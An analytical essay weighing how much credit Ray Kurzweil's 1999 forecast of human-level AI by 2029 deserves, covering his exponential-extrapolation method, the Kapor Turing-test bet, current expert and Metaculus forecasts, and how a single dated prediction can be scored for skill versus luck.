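# How much credit Kurzweil's 2029 forecast earns for exponential extrapolation

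## The 2029 forecast and the claims made for it

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and writer who forecast in 1999 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In the 1970s and 1980s he built systems that recognised printed characters, including the first reading machine for the blind, and then a synthesizer that could imitate orchestral instruments. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he began tracking technological trends because he wanted to work only on things that the computers of the near future could run. He joined Google in 2012.

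The forecast year is now three years away, and many experts and forecasters name dates close to it. People therefore cite Kurzweil's old prediction as evidence in an argument about forecasting methods. If he got the date right from a graph of computing prices, perhaps such graphs deserve more trust than they usually get.

Kurzweil reasoned that the computing power $1,000 buys had grown exponentially for about a century and would match a human brain's in the early 2020s. Meanwhile, he expected scanners, improving on a similar curve, to show engineers how the brain works, and the engineers to copy its methods into software. *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review of his book in The Christian Science Monitor, places both steps between 2020 and 2025.

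Exponential extrapolation, the method behind the first step, assumes that a quantity that has grown by a steady or rising factor each year will keep doing so. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, a dollar buys roughly 180 times as much computing power after ten years. He thinks most people underrate such growth because they project in straight lines. In a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations conversation, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he gives the example of the Human Genome Project. Seven years in, he says, scientists had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics concluded that the whole would take 700 years. Kurzweil reasoned that seven yearly doublings would turn 1 percent into more than 100 percent, so he expected the work to end about seven years later,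 as he says it did.

Kurzweil explains the growth by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of a technology, especially computing, helps people build the next. But predicting a date for human-level AI from even a perfectly steady curve also requires a threshold, an estimate of how much computing a mind needs. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), which summarizes a related argument in his 2005 book, describes the threshold there as a guess.

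### How the wording changed

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, human judges hold text conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

Kurzweil had been much less exact in *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He wrote that reports of a computer passing the test would probably begin in the first decade of the new century, with experts disputing the judges and the time allowed. He put the date when no reasonable person familiar with the field would doubt that computers could pass at "sometime between 2020 and 2070". He added that nothing guaranteed he would do better than Turing, who had expected success by 2000.

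That is a fifty-year range, and 2029 falls in the first fifth of it. Kurzweil misremembered the range as narrower in 2017, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had bounded the date between the early 2020s and the late 2030s. The mistake is understandable, but the true range matters for judging the method. In the same conversation, he said that he found the exponential curve in 1981 and projected it to 2050 then. So he already had the curve when he wrote down a fifty-year range, and something else must have narrowed that range to a single year.

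Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date since 1999. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that the two men wrote and that Kurzweil considers much harder than other versions of the test. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated the forecast and added a second, that around 2045 people would merge with AI and multiply their intelligence beyond recognition. In a July 2006 talk, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, Kurzweil said that machines would be capable of passing the Turing test within a quarter of a century.

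By 2024 Kurzweil was speaking mostly of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In June of that year Marcus (2024), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, mistakenly reported that Kurzweil had moved his date to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil wrote to correct him, saying that he had neither revised nor redefined the forecast. He still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and he still expected it by 2029. He added that matching the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. But in an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he set the bar for AGI above the educated human, requiring it to do whatever any human can do, and do it better.

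Kurzweil has claimed for years that no trick of language processing can get a machine through a properly run Turing test, so passing requires the full range of human intelligence. If he is right, the move from the Turing test to AGI did not change the forecast. But in an interview that Coconote transcribed, he also called the Turing test "not that significant" beside AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the two goals being equivalent. A machine could also achieve one without the other. A few hours of typed conversation leave many cognitive tasks untested, and a machine able to do all of those tasks might still give itself away by being too quick at arithmetic. Kurzweil himself says in his 2024 book that a machine will have to hide some of its ability in order to pass.

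### The claim of vindication and the Stanford conference

In 2024 Kurzweil told several audiences that events had supported his forecast. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) said that everybody now agreed AGI was very soon. In his book of that year, he writes that forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities for future events, hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was drafting. By May 2022, he writes, they "exactly agreed with me" on 2029. They later moved as early as 2026, and he jokes that this put him among the slow.

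A forecast of this sort is usually reported as a median, the date by which a forecaster or group gives the event a 50 percent chance. A group with a median of 2029 therefore thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then, which is weaker than agreeing that it will. Metaculus is also not a poll of AI researchers, although Kurzweil presented it as one in 2022 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*.

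His case also depends on a contrast with the past, which he draws using a story about Stanford University. In the TED version, Stanford held an international conference about his prediction, and the hundreds of AI scientists who came agreed that AGI would arrive, but in 100 years. The details vary. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution* (2016), he said that a poll there had produced a consensus of hundreds of years, with a quarter of the experts answering "never". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he gave the average as 100 years, said 20 percent had answered "never", and dated the conference to 1999. He put attendance at about a thousand in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) and BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. In Barcelona in March 2025, he put it at several hundred and said he had been the only attendee at the Stanford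 conference to expect AGI by 2029.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a symposium at Stanford on the afternoon of 1 April 2000 on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil's book and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec had prompted the question. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, passed on the official announcement, which described the symposium as "free and open to the public". Stanford's computer science department was one of seven sponsors. Nine people took part, including Hofstadter. Several worked in or near AI, but the panel also included a radio astronomer, a magazine editor and a nanotechnologist. The editor, Kevin Kelly, gives the same month and organiser in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*.

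Kurzweil is right that hundreds came. An attendee's account in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) puts the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. But the event was open to the public, and neither the announcement nor the attendee's long account mentions a poll. The audience joined the discussion for the last third of the programme, so there may have been an unrecorded show of hands, but that would be a poor survey of AI experts. Hofstadter also told the audience that he had stacked the panel with people already open to the idea of machine sentience.

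The claim that Kurzweil stood alone has less support. Moravec also spoke, and a transcript of his talk is in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. He described four generations of robots, with the last able to reason in the abstract, and expected the whole development to take "thirty, forty years", which he called about the same time scale that all the speakers had been discussing. That means 2030 to 2040 if counted from the day of the talk, or 2040 to 2050 if counted from the first generation, which he thought might appear by 2010. Either way, his forecast was much closer to Kurzweil's than to a hundred years. The one real difference he noted was that Kurzweil looked to reverse-engineering the brain, while Moravec expected machines to advance step by step from the abilities of a lizard.

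Another gathering at about the same time provides similar evidence. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported that most of a panel at Carnegie Mellon University expected computers to match or surpass human reasoning within fifty years. The magazine called the panel "mostly true believers", so, like Hofstadter's, it cannot represent the whole field. But the claim of a hundred-year consensus rests on Kurzweil's memory, and others have begun to repeat it without attributing it to him. MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), a conference programme, states it as fact.

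Kurzweil was probably earlier than most. His book cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence fell around 2060. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, Bill Gates said in 2016 that it would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil claimed, which works out at about 2080 or later. The difference between being earlier than most and being alone against predictions of a century matters because the more improbable a forecast looked when it was made, the more its success would count in favour of the method that produced it. Another speaker on the same stage gave a date near Kurzweil's, so his forecast was less of an outlier than the story suggests.

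### Four verdicts

Kurzweil thinks the method worked. When the host of Science Friday asked why he had been right and the experts wrong, he answered, "Because I have a graph". On a logarithmic scale, the graph's line had run straight since 1939, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits. He had reckoned that a mind needs about a trillion calculations per second, which the line would reach in 2029. The 1999 book put the brain's capacity some twenty thousand times higher, so this account of the derivation also needs checking. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, agrees that the method worked. In *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Diamandis (2026) writes that his mentor has been right about when things would happen, and that human-level AI by 2029 is on track. The newspaper To Vima describes the prediction as playing out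 "with mathematical precision".

A sceptic can answer that the date was a lucky hit. Turing had said 2000, Minsky (by Kurzweil's account) once thought a semester might be enough, Moravec gave a range that began near Kurzweil's date, and others said centuries or never. With guesses spread so widely, one was bound to land near the truth. The argument is stronger if AI needed new ideas as well as faster machines. According to The Integrity Papers, the computer scientist John Holland, at Stanford, was waiting for the next conceptual breakthrough, and nobody can predict the timing of a breakthrough from a price curve. Kurzweil replies that he drew his curve in 1981, rather than fitting it to the past afterwards, and that computing has followed it since. This is a fair defence of the curve but a weaker defence of the date, which also depends on the threshold and the software.

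Others would give credit for part of the reasoning. The New Republic, under the headline "Right—Sort Of", finds that many of Kurzweil's long-range claims about compounding computing power proved very accurate, but calls him perhaps "arrogantly overconfident" about energy and resources. The critic Edward Rothstein had drawn a similar distinction when the 1999 book was new. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he found it extremely suggestive that the pace of technological change might not depend on any particular technology, but was not convinced that machines would take the path Kurzweil had laid out. On this view, a reader can accept the trend without accepting the path.

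Some people think the question is premature because a forecast of AGI earns no credit until AGI exists. Among named critics, Marcus comes closest to this view. He praised Kurzweil for holding to his position and stood by his own prediction that 2029 will pass without AGI. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says he thinks everyone tends to see a goal as very hard and distinctively human until AI reaches it, and then to think less of the achievement. He recalls, without meaning it as a criticism, that in October 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio thought machines were at least two decades from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it, and Poggio then doubted whether the ability amounted to real intelligence. The anecdote is a good warning against moving the goal once a machine has reached it, but it does not show that a machine has reached AGI.

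Much of the disagreement comes from treating the forecast's date, method and mechanism as one claim. The date is 2029, and the method is exponential extrapolation. The mechanism is copying a scanned brain into software, which is how Kurzweil expected cheap computing to produce intelligence. Suppose someone predicts a train's arrival from its speed and planned route, and the train arrives on time by another route. The prediction was wrong about the route, and the arrival time alone doesn't show whether it was right about the speed. Similarly, AGI could arrive in 2029 without Kurzweil being right about the mechanism, and a delay until 2035 would not by itself discredit the method.

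The first check is whether any machine has passed the test, because the forecast can't count as a hit until one has. The second is how well a single success can distinguish skill from luck, and the third is Kurzweil's other forecasts, which offer a larger sample of the same method. After these, it is worth going through his derivation link by link and considering how much credit a right answer deserves when some of the links failed. Bio Anchors, a model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, is a useful comparison here because it started from sounder premises and arrived at a later date. The last check is the agreement of today's experts, which supports Kurzweil only to the extent that they based their dates on evidence that doesn't share the errors in his.

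## Checking whether the date has been met

Whether Kurzweil's forecast succeeds depends only on whether a machine with the abilities he described exists by the end of 2029, not on what other people expect. If every AI researcher predicted the same date, success would look more likely, but the forecast could not yet be counted as correct.

Most news about AGI is about predictions, so it is easy to confuse predictions of AGI with its arrival. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. That article describes people changing their minds, and Kurzweil also described opinion when he said at TED that everybody now agrees AGI is very soon. Current forecasts are still useful because they estimate the odds that his prediction will come true, and readers can check his claim of general agreement against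 them.

### Where the current forecasts fall

On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. In October 2026 the median forecast was 8 November 2030, ten months after Kurzweil's deadline, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

If that range marks the quartiles, the forecasters put the chance at 25 percent by the first date and 50 percent by the median, 957 days later. The end of 2029 comes 645 days after the first date, or about 67 percent of the way to the median. Spreading the 25 percentage points evenly over that period gives 25 + 0.67 × 25, or roughly 42 percent by Kurzweil's deadline. If the range instead covers the middle 80 percent of the probability, the chance rises from 10 to 50 percent over the same period, and the same method gives 10 + 0.67 × 40, or roughly 37 percent. On either reading, the forecasters think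 Kurzweil's prediction is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

Metaculus, however, uses its own definition of general AI, which has four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, finds this definition too strict because it requires general robotic skill, and robotics is behind the rest of the field. Kurzweil's wording does not require that skill. The review also finds the definition too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas, so a machine could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has a median of 3 September 2027 and a range that ends on 1 November 2029.

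The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although they call for a pause themselves. Without that assumption, their odds should be lower.

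Their views have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo saw even odds of a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, by mid-2028.

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to follow opinion for three years gives much later dates. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its members as top AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and members of the public. For the panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, the median expert gave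 an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of arrival before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065.

People often quote 2050 without the supposition. The supposition has an 80 percent chance of being true, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall even-odds date is nearer 2057. The date is also later because the question's bar is well above the educated human of Kurzweil's definition, and because the panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

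*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, gives a similar picture. The combined forecast of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences was a 50 percent chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. Two older forecasts in the 80,000 Hours review use the Metaculus definition. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who follow AI closely, put the chance of meeting it by 2030 at about 28 percent. A year earlier, 33 superforecasters who did not specialise in AI estimated that the chance would not reach 25 percent until the late 2040s.

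| Forecast | What has to exist | Even odds by | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | Just over 75%, if the range marks quartiles |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Around the end of 2027 | Higher than their 35–65% for the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | About 42%, on the same reading |
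| Samotsvety, 2023 | The same | Not given | About 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 | Under 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Under 20% |

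The 2029 date is close to those from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project but about twenty years earlier than those from the researchers and the panel, so Kurzweil is wrong to say "everybody."

The later dates deserve somewhat less weight, because the people who gave them have underestimated AI progress on questions that have already been settled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath,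 a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 percent.

Errors in the other direction have been smaller. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by August the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Correcting each group's forecasts for its known bias moves the late dates earlier and the earliest ones a little later. That makes 2029 more plausible than the surveys suggest, but the corrections are rough, because researchers who were twenty-eight years off about mathematics may not be equally far off about planning, teaching or management.

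### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's wager with Mitchell Kapor is the only version of his forecast with a procedure for deciding who was right. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules, and a trial under them works as follows.

1. A committee of three people runs the test. Kurzweil or his nominee takes one seat, Kapor or his nominee takes another, and those two choose a third member with a middle-ground view. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses for them.
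2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. All of them must be free of implants or other enhancements to their intelligence.
3. Each judge exchanges text messages with each foil and with the computer for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human, and all four may invent a life history.
4. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
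5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer satisfies both the fourth and fifth steps before the end of 2029. Otherwise, Kapor wins. Either man can call for an early session if he finds the money, and a final session is due in 2029.

A session contains at least three such trials, but the rules do not say how many the computer has to pass. The committee will have to decide, and its decision could settle the bet. If no judge could tell the computer from a person, the judges would rank the four candidates at random and call the lowest one the machine. The computer would then have the same chance as any foil of finishing in any place, and it would need to finish in the top half or tie for a place there. Counting ties, it would pass a single trial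 between half and three-quarters of the time. It would probably lose if the committee required three passes out of three, but it would win at least seven times in eight if one pass were enough.

Forecasters nonetheless favour Kurzweil. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about this bet, 524 people put his chance of winning at 85 percent in September 2025. That month, a smaller group on the site gave a median date of 11 April 2029 for a machine passing a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges. By the interpolation used above, that implies only about a 54 percent chance by the deadline. One group may simply have been more optimistic than the other, but the choice of judges probably matters too. Someone who knows how language models tend to fail can test a lot in two hours, and the rules of the bet let the committee decide whether to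 choose such judges.

Machines have already passed shorter tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In their experiment, each participant typed for five minutes to a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a young, internet-savvy character, over the real person in 73 percent of its rounds. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 percent.

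This was a fair test of the sort Turing described, and GPT-4.5 passed it. That result would not have won the bet, because Kapor's judges get at least 24 times as long with each candidate and compare the computer with three people rather than one. Over two hours, a machine has to keep an invented life consistent, remember what it said in the first ten minutes, and handle whatever puzzles and traps the judge has had time to think up.

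The experiment also counts against treating the Turing test as a measure of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 passed for human in only 36 percent of its rounds when it had no character to play. A page of instructions for playing one doubled that score without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning ability. So the test depends heavily on acting, and a machine could get better at acting without getting any closer to doing every cognitive task that an educated person can.

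### What AI can do now

AI has gone furthest past ordinary human ability in mathematics. Several systems got perfect scores on the problems of the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Todd reports that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems.

Software is another strength. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a programming task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI's success rate drops below 80 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model from Anthropic reached three hours and six minutes in May 2026, about what the panel had expected for the end of the year. Lifland and colleagues write that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up.

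The failures are in more everyday tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the Bio Anchors model, listed ten things that AI might do during the year, and in August she graded them on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). An AI had finished a Pokémon game in about fifty hours, close to the time a ten-year-old would need. In Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of twenty-one at a slightly higher one, even with software built for that game. No AI had written a text adventure with ten hours of good play.

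Cotra's strongest doubt was whether an AI could organise an ordinary wedding for a hundred guests, which means finding a venue within budget, negotiating with caterers, tracking replies and keeping the seating plan up to date. In August she judged this doubt "very clearly far from falsified", and she expected weak reliability and judgement to cause the most problems on a project of that size. She was unsure whether AI could organise even a child's birthday party for twenty. It seemed to have every skill needed, but she could find no case of an AI organising one from beginning to end.

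These failures are enough to show that AI had not met Kurzweil's definition in August. The definition covers *any* cognitive task an educated human can do, so a single ordinary task that AI can't do keeps the forecast unfulfilled, even if AI can prove many theorems. Plenty of educated people have organised a wedding, and nothing since August has shown that AI can handle this kind of work. But the forecast has three years left, and Cotra found AI reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

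Gary Marcus expects those three years to pass without the forecast being met. He has long argued that systems trained on huge amounts of data do well on problems resembling that data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, and that more computing power will not fix this. The past year's progress on open problems in mathematics counts against his view, because an open problem has no existing solution for a system to have seen. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this progress, in July 2025, and that Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about that, and the mistake weakens his general argument.

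It is weaker evidence against Marcus's prediction about 2029. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can tell whether a proof works, so an AI can make many attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Wedding planning doesn't allow this, because a couple has one wedding and no program can verify the seating plan beforehand. Cotra raises a related problem with her own scorecard. She chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI, so fast progress on them may overstate progress on the vaguer work that fills most jobs. Marcus could be wrong about mathematics and still be right that some of that work will remain beyond AI at the end of 2029.

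### How the definition changes the score

The choice of definition can move a forecast by more than most disagreements about technology do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point to the survey by Grace and colleagues. In that survey, the same body of researchers gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap makes sense, because employers take time to adopt machines and may keep people on for other reasons. But 80,000 Hours notes that an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, and 69 years is a long time for adoption. The researchers may not have thought both questions through. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

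Shifts of that size decide whether a forecast with a deadline succeeds or fails. Suppose that on 31 December 2029 the best AI has won the Kapor bet and can out-reason any mathematician, but still handles weddings badly. Kurzweil's forecast would succeed under the Turing test wording of 1999, fail under the educated-human definition he gave Marcus in 2024, and fall even further short of the higher bar in his October 2024 interview. His defenders and critics could reach opposite verdicts by choosing different wordings, even if they agreed on every fact about the machine.

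The choice of definition can also make a correct forecast count as wrong. An AI that did all the thinking of an educated adult but had no competent robot body would meet Kurzweil's wording but fail the general question on Metaculus. If the definition requires AGI to transform the economy, a machine could have the necessary abilities in 2029 but not count as AGI until years later. Todd found that at the end of 2025 AI was assisting with 5.7 percent of work tasks but had not yet had large effects on employment or output.

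Leaving the term undefined is worse, since almost any result will then fit. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction "AGI 2027", discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. Benaich ends his list of forecasts for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and no definition. He is otherwise unusually strict. He grades his forecasts every year, and he gave his previous ten only two clear hits, five partial ones and three misses. He also requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest.

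That rule suits Kurzweil's case if we also hold each forecast to its original wording. The terms of the bet then decide the Turing test forecast, and comparison with an educated human decides the AGI forecast. Kurzweil has long treated the two as equivalent. If a machine wins him the bet in 2029 but still can't do what an ordinary graduate can, he will have been right about the date of the Turing test but wrong that passing it amounts to AGI.

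## Scoring a single dated forecast: luck and skill

If AGI arrives close to 2029, under a definition that everyone accepts, Kurzweil will have been right, and so will anyone who picked that year at random. A single success can't show with certainty whether a forecast came from skill or luck, but it can shift the odds, and a few assumptions are enough to estimate by how much.

### Why a bare date has no score

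Forecasting researchers usually grade probabilities with the Brier score or the logarithmic score, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the same forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score.

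Both scores are strictly proper, which means they give forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs (*The psychology of intelligence analysis*, 2015). Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely will get the best average score by saying 70, rather than a bolder or more cautious number. The logarithmic score also works for dates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines it by the density of the forecast at the value that occurs. For a date, that density is the probability per year the forecaster had put on the time when the event happened.

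Kurzweil gave a year and no probability, so neither score applies until somebody decides what he meant. The choice makes a large difference.

| Chance he is taken to have meant | Brier score if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it arrives | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
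| 95% | Under 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

If Kurzweil's forecast is read as a 50 percent chance, he gets the same score whatever happens, but if it is read as 95 percent, he gets either a nearly perfect score or a terrible one. He and Kapor put up equal stakes in their bet, so he presumably thought he had at least an even chance of winning. That is only a rough lower bound, since the winnings go to charity and the publicity was worth something to both men.

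A forecast with a year is still much better than one with no date. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that a prediction that something "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10 percent or as high as 90, which makes it very hard to prove wrong. Kurzweil's forecast can plainly fail, but a single year can mean several things. An arrival in 2026 would be a small miss if 2029 is his median, but a complete success if 2029 is the date by which he feels nearly sure.

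*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the choice of error measure can determine which forecaster looks best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the values and forecast its true average each day. An "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The knowledgeable forecaster won on squared error, as expected. But the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error and easily beat her on percentage error, while the optimist won on error relative to the forecast. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have ranked any of the three first. Gneiting concludes that forecasters must know the measure in advance, or be told whether to report a mean, a median or something else. Nobody set such terms for Kurzweil in 1999, so any score for his date depends on a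 spread that the scorer has to supply.

### What one hit is worth

A simple example needs three assumptions, and nobody has measured any of the numbers in them.

- A hit means that AGI arrives within a five-year window centred on the forecast year, so between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031.
- A skilled method scores a hit 40 percent of the time.
- A guesser picks a year at random from a span of sixty years, and so scores a hit 5 times in 60, or 1 in 12.

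The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For a hit, it is 0.40 divided by 0.083, or 4.8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who gave Kurzweil's method a 20 percent chance of being skilled started with odds of 1 to 4. A hit would raise those odds to 4.8 to 4, which is a 55 percent chance. For a miss, the ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.917, or about 0.65, which would lower the chance from 20 percent to 14 percent. A hit would therefore change this person's estimate a good deal more than a miss would.

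The ratio is related to the logarithmic score. For a hit, the skilled method scores 0.92 and the guesser scores 2.48. The difference, 1.57, is the logarithm of 4.8.

The 40 percent figure is generous to the skilled method. If the method's uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on the middle of 2029, a 40 percent chance of landing in a five-year window requires a standard deviation of about 4.8 years, which would be remarkably precise for a forecast made thirty years ahead. In 1990 Kurzweil gave a fifty-year range. If he had spread his confidence evenly over it, each five-year window would have had a 10 percent chance, and a hit would have a ratio of only 1.2. The example therefore assumes four times the precision he claimed for the method in 1990.

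On the same bell curve, an arrival in the middle of 2035 would still be about 2.3 times more probable under the skilled method than under the guess. An arrival early in 2038 would be equally probable under both, and only a later one would favour guessing. If the forecast has failed on 1 January 2030, that would therefore be only weak evidence against the method.

### How far Kurzweil was picked afterwards

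The ratio of 4.8 assumes that someone chose to test Kurzweil before knowing the result. Suppose instead that twenty people named dates and attention later went to whoever came closest. If all twenty were guessing, the chance that they all miss is (11/12)²⁰, or about 18 percent, so at least one hits about 82 percent of the time. Among twenty skilled forecasters, at least one would almost certainly hit. The ratio is then 1 to 0.82, or about 1.2, so a hit by someone in the group is very weak evidence of skill.

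| Independent forecasts to choose from | Chance of at least one hit by guessing | Chance with skill | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 40% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 23% | 78% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 35% | 92% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 58% | 99% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 82% | Nearly 100% | 1.2 |

These figures assume a judge who hears only about the winner and treats everyone in the pool as using the same method. A judge who can see all twenty dates should count the hits instead, because skill would produce about eight and guessing would produce fewer than two. Other people's predictions from similar trends would therefore be useful evidence.

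| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What was to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Hardware equal to a human brain | Before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Hardware equal to a human brain, in cheap machines | The 2020s |
| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 |
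| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 |

Moravec's book *Mind Children*, in the first row, fits a forecast of AI around 2030 much better than one of 2010. The relevant section is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Moravec expected the largest machines to match a brain in 2010, but he thought that progress depended on the computing power most researchers could get, usually about that of a personal computer, so the later of his two hardware dates is the one that matters for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who distrusts forecasts based on the brain's computing power, takes the book to have predicted AI in 2010. On that reading, the forecast failed badly. The book does leave room for a favourable choice afterwards, because an admirer could have pointed to the supercomputer date if AI had arrived in 2010.

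Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom made a case for the first third of the century. Neither named a single year. If AGI arrived in 2029, a logarithmic score would give Vinge's 25-year range much less credit than Kurzweil's single date.

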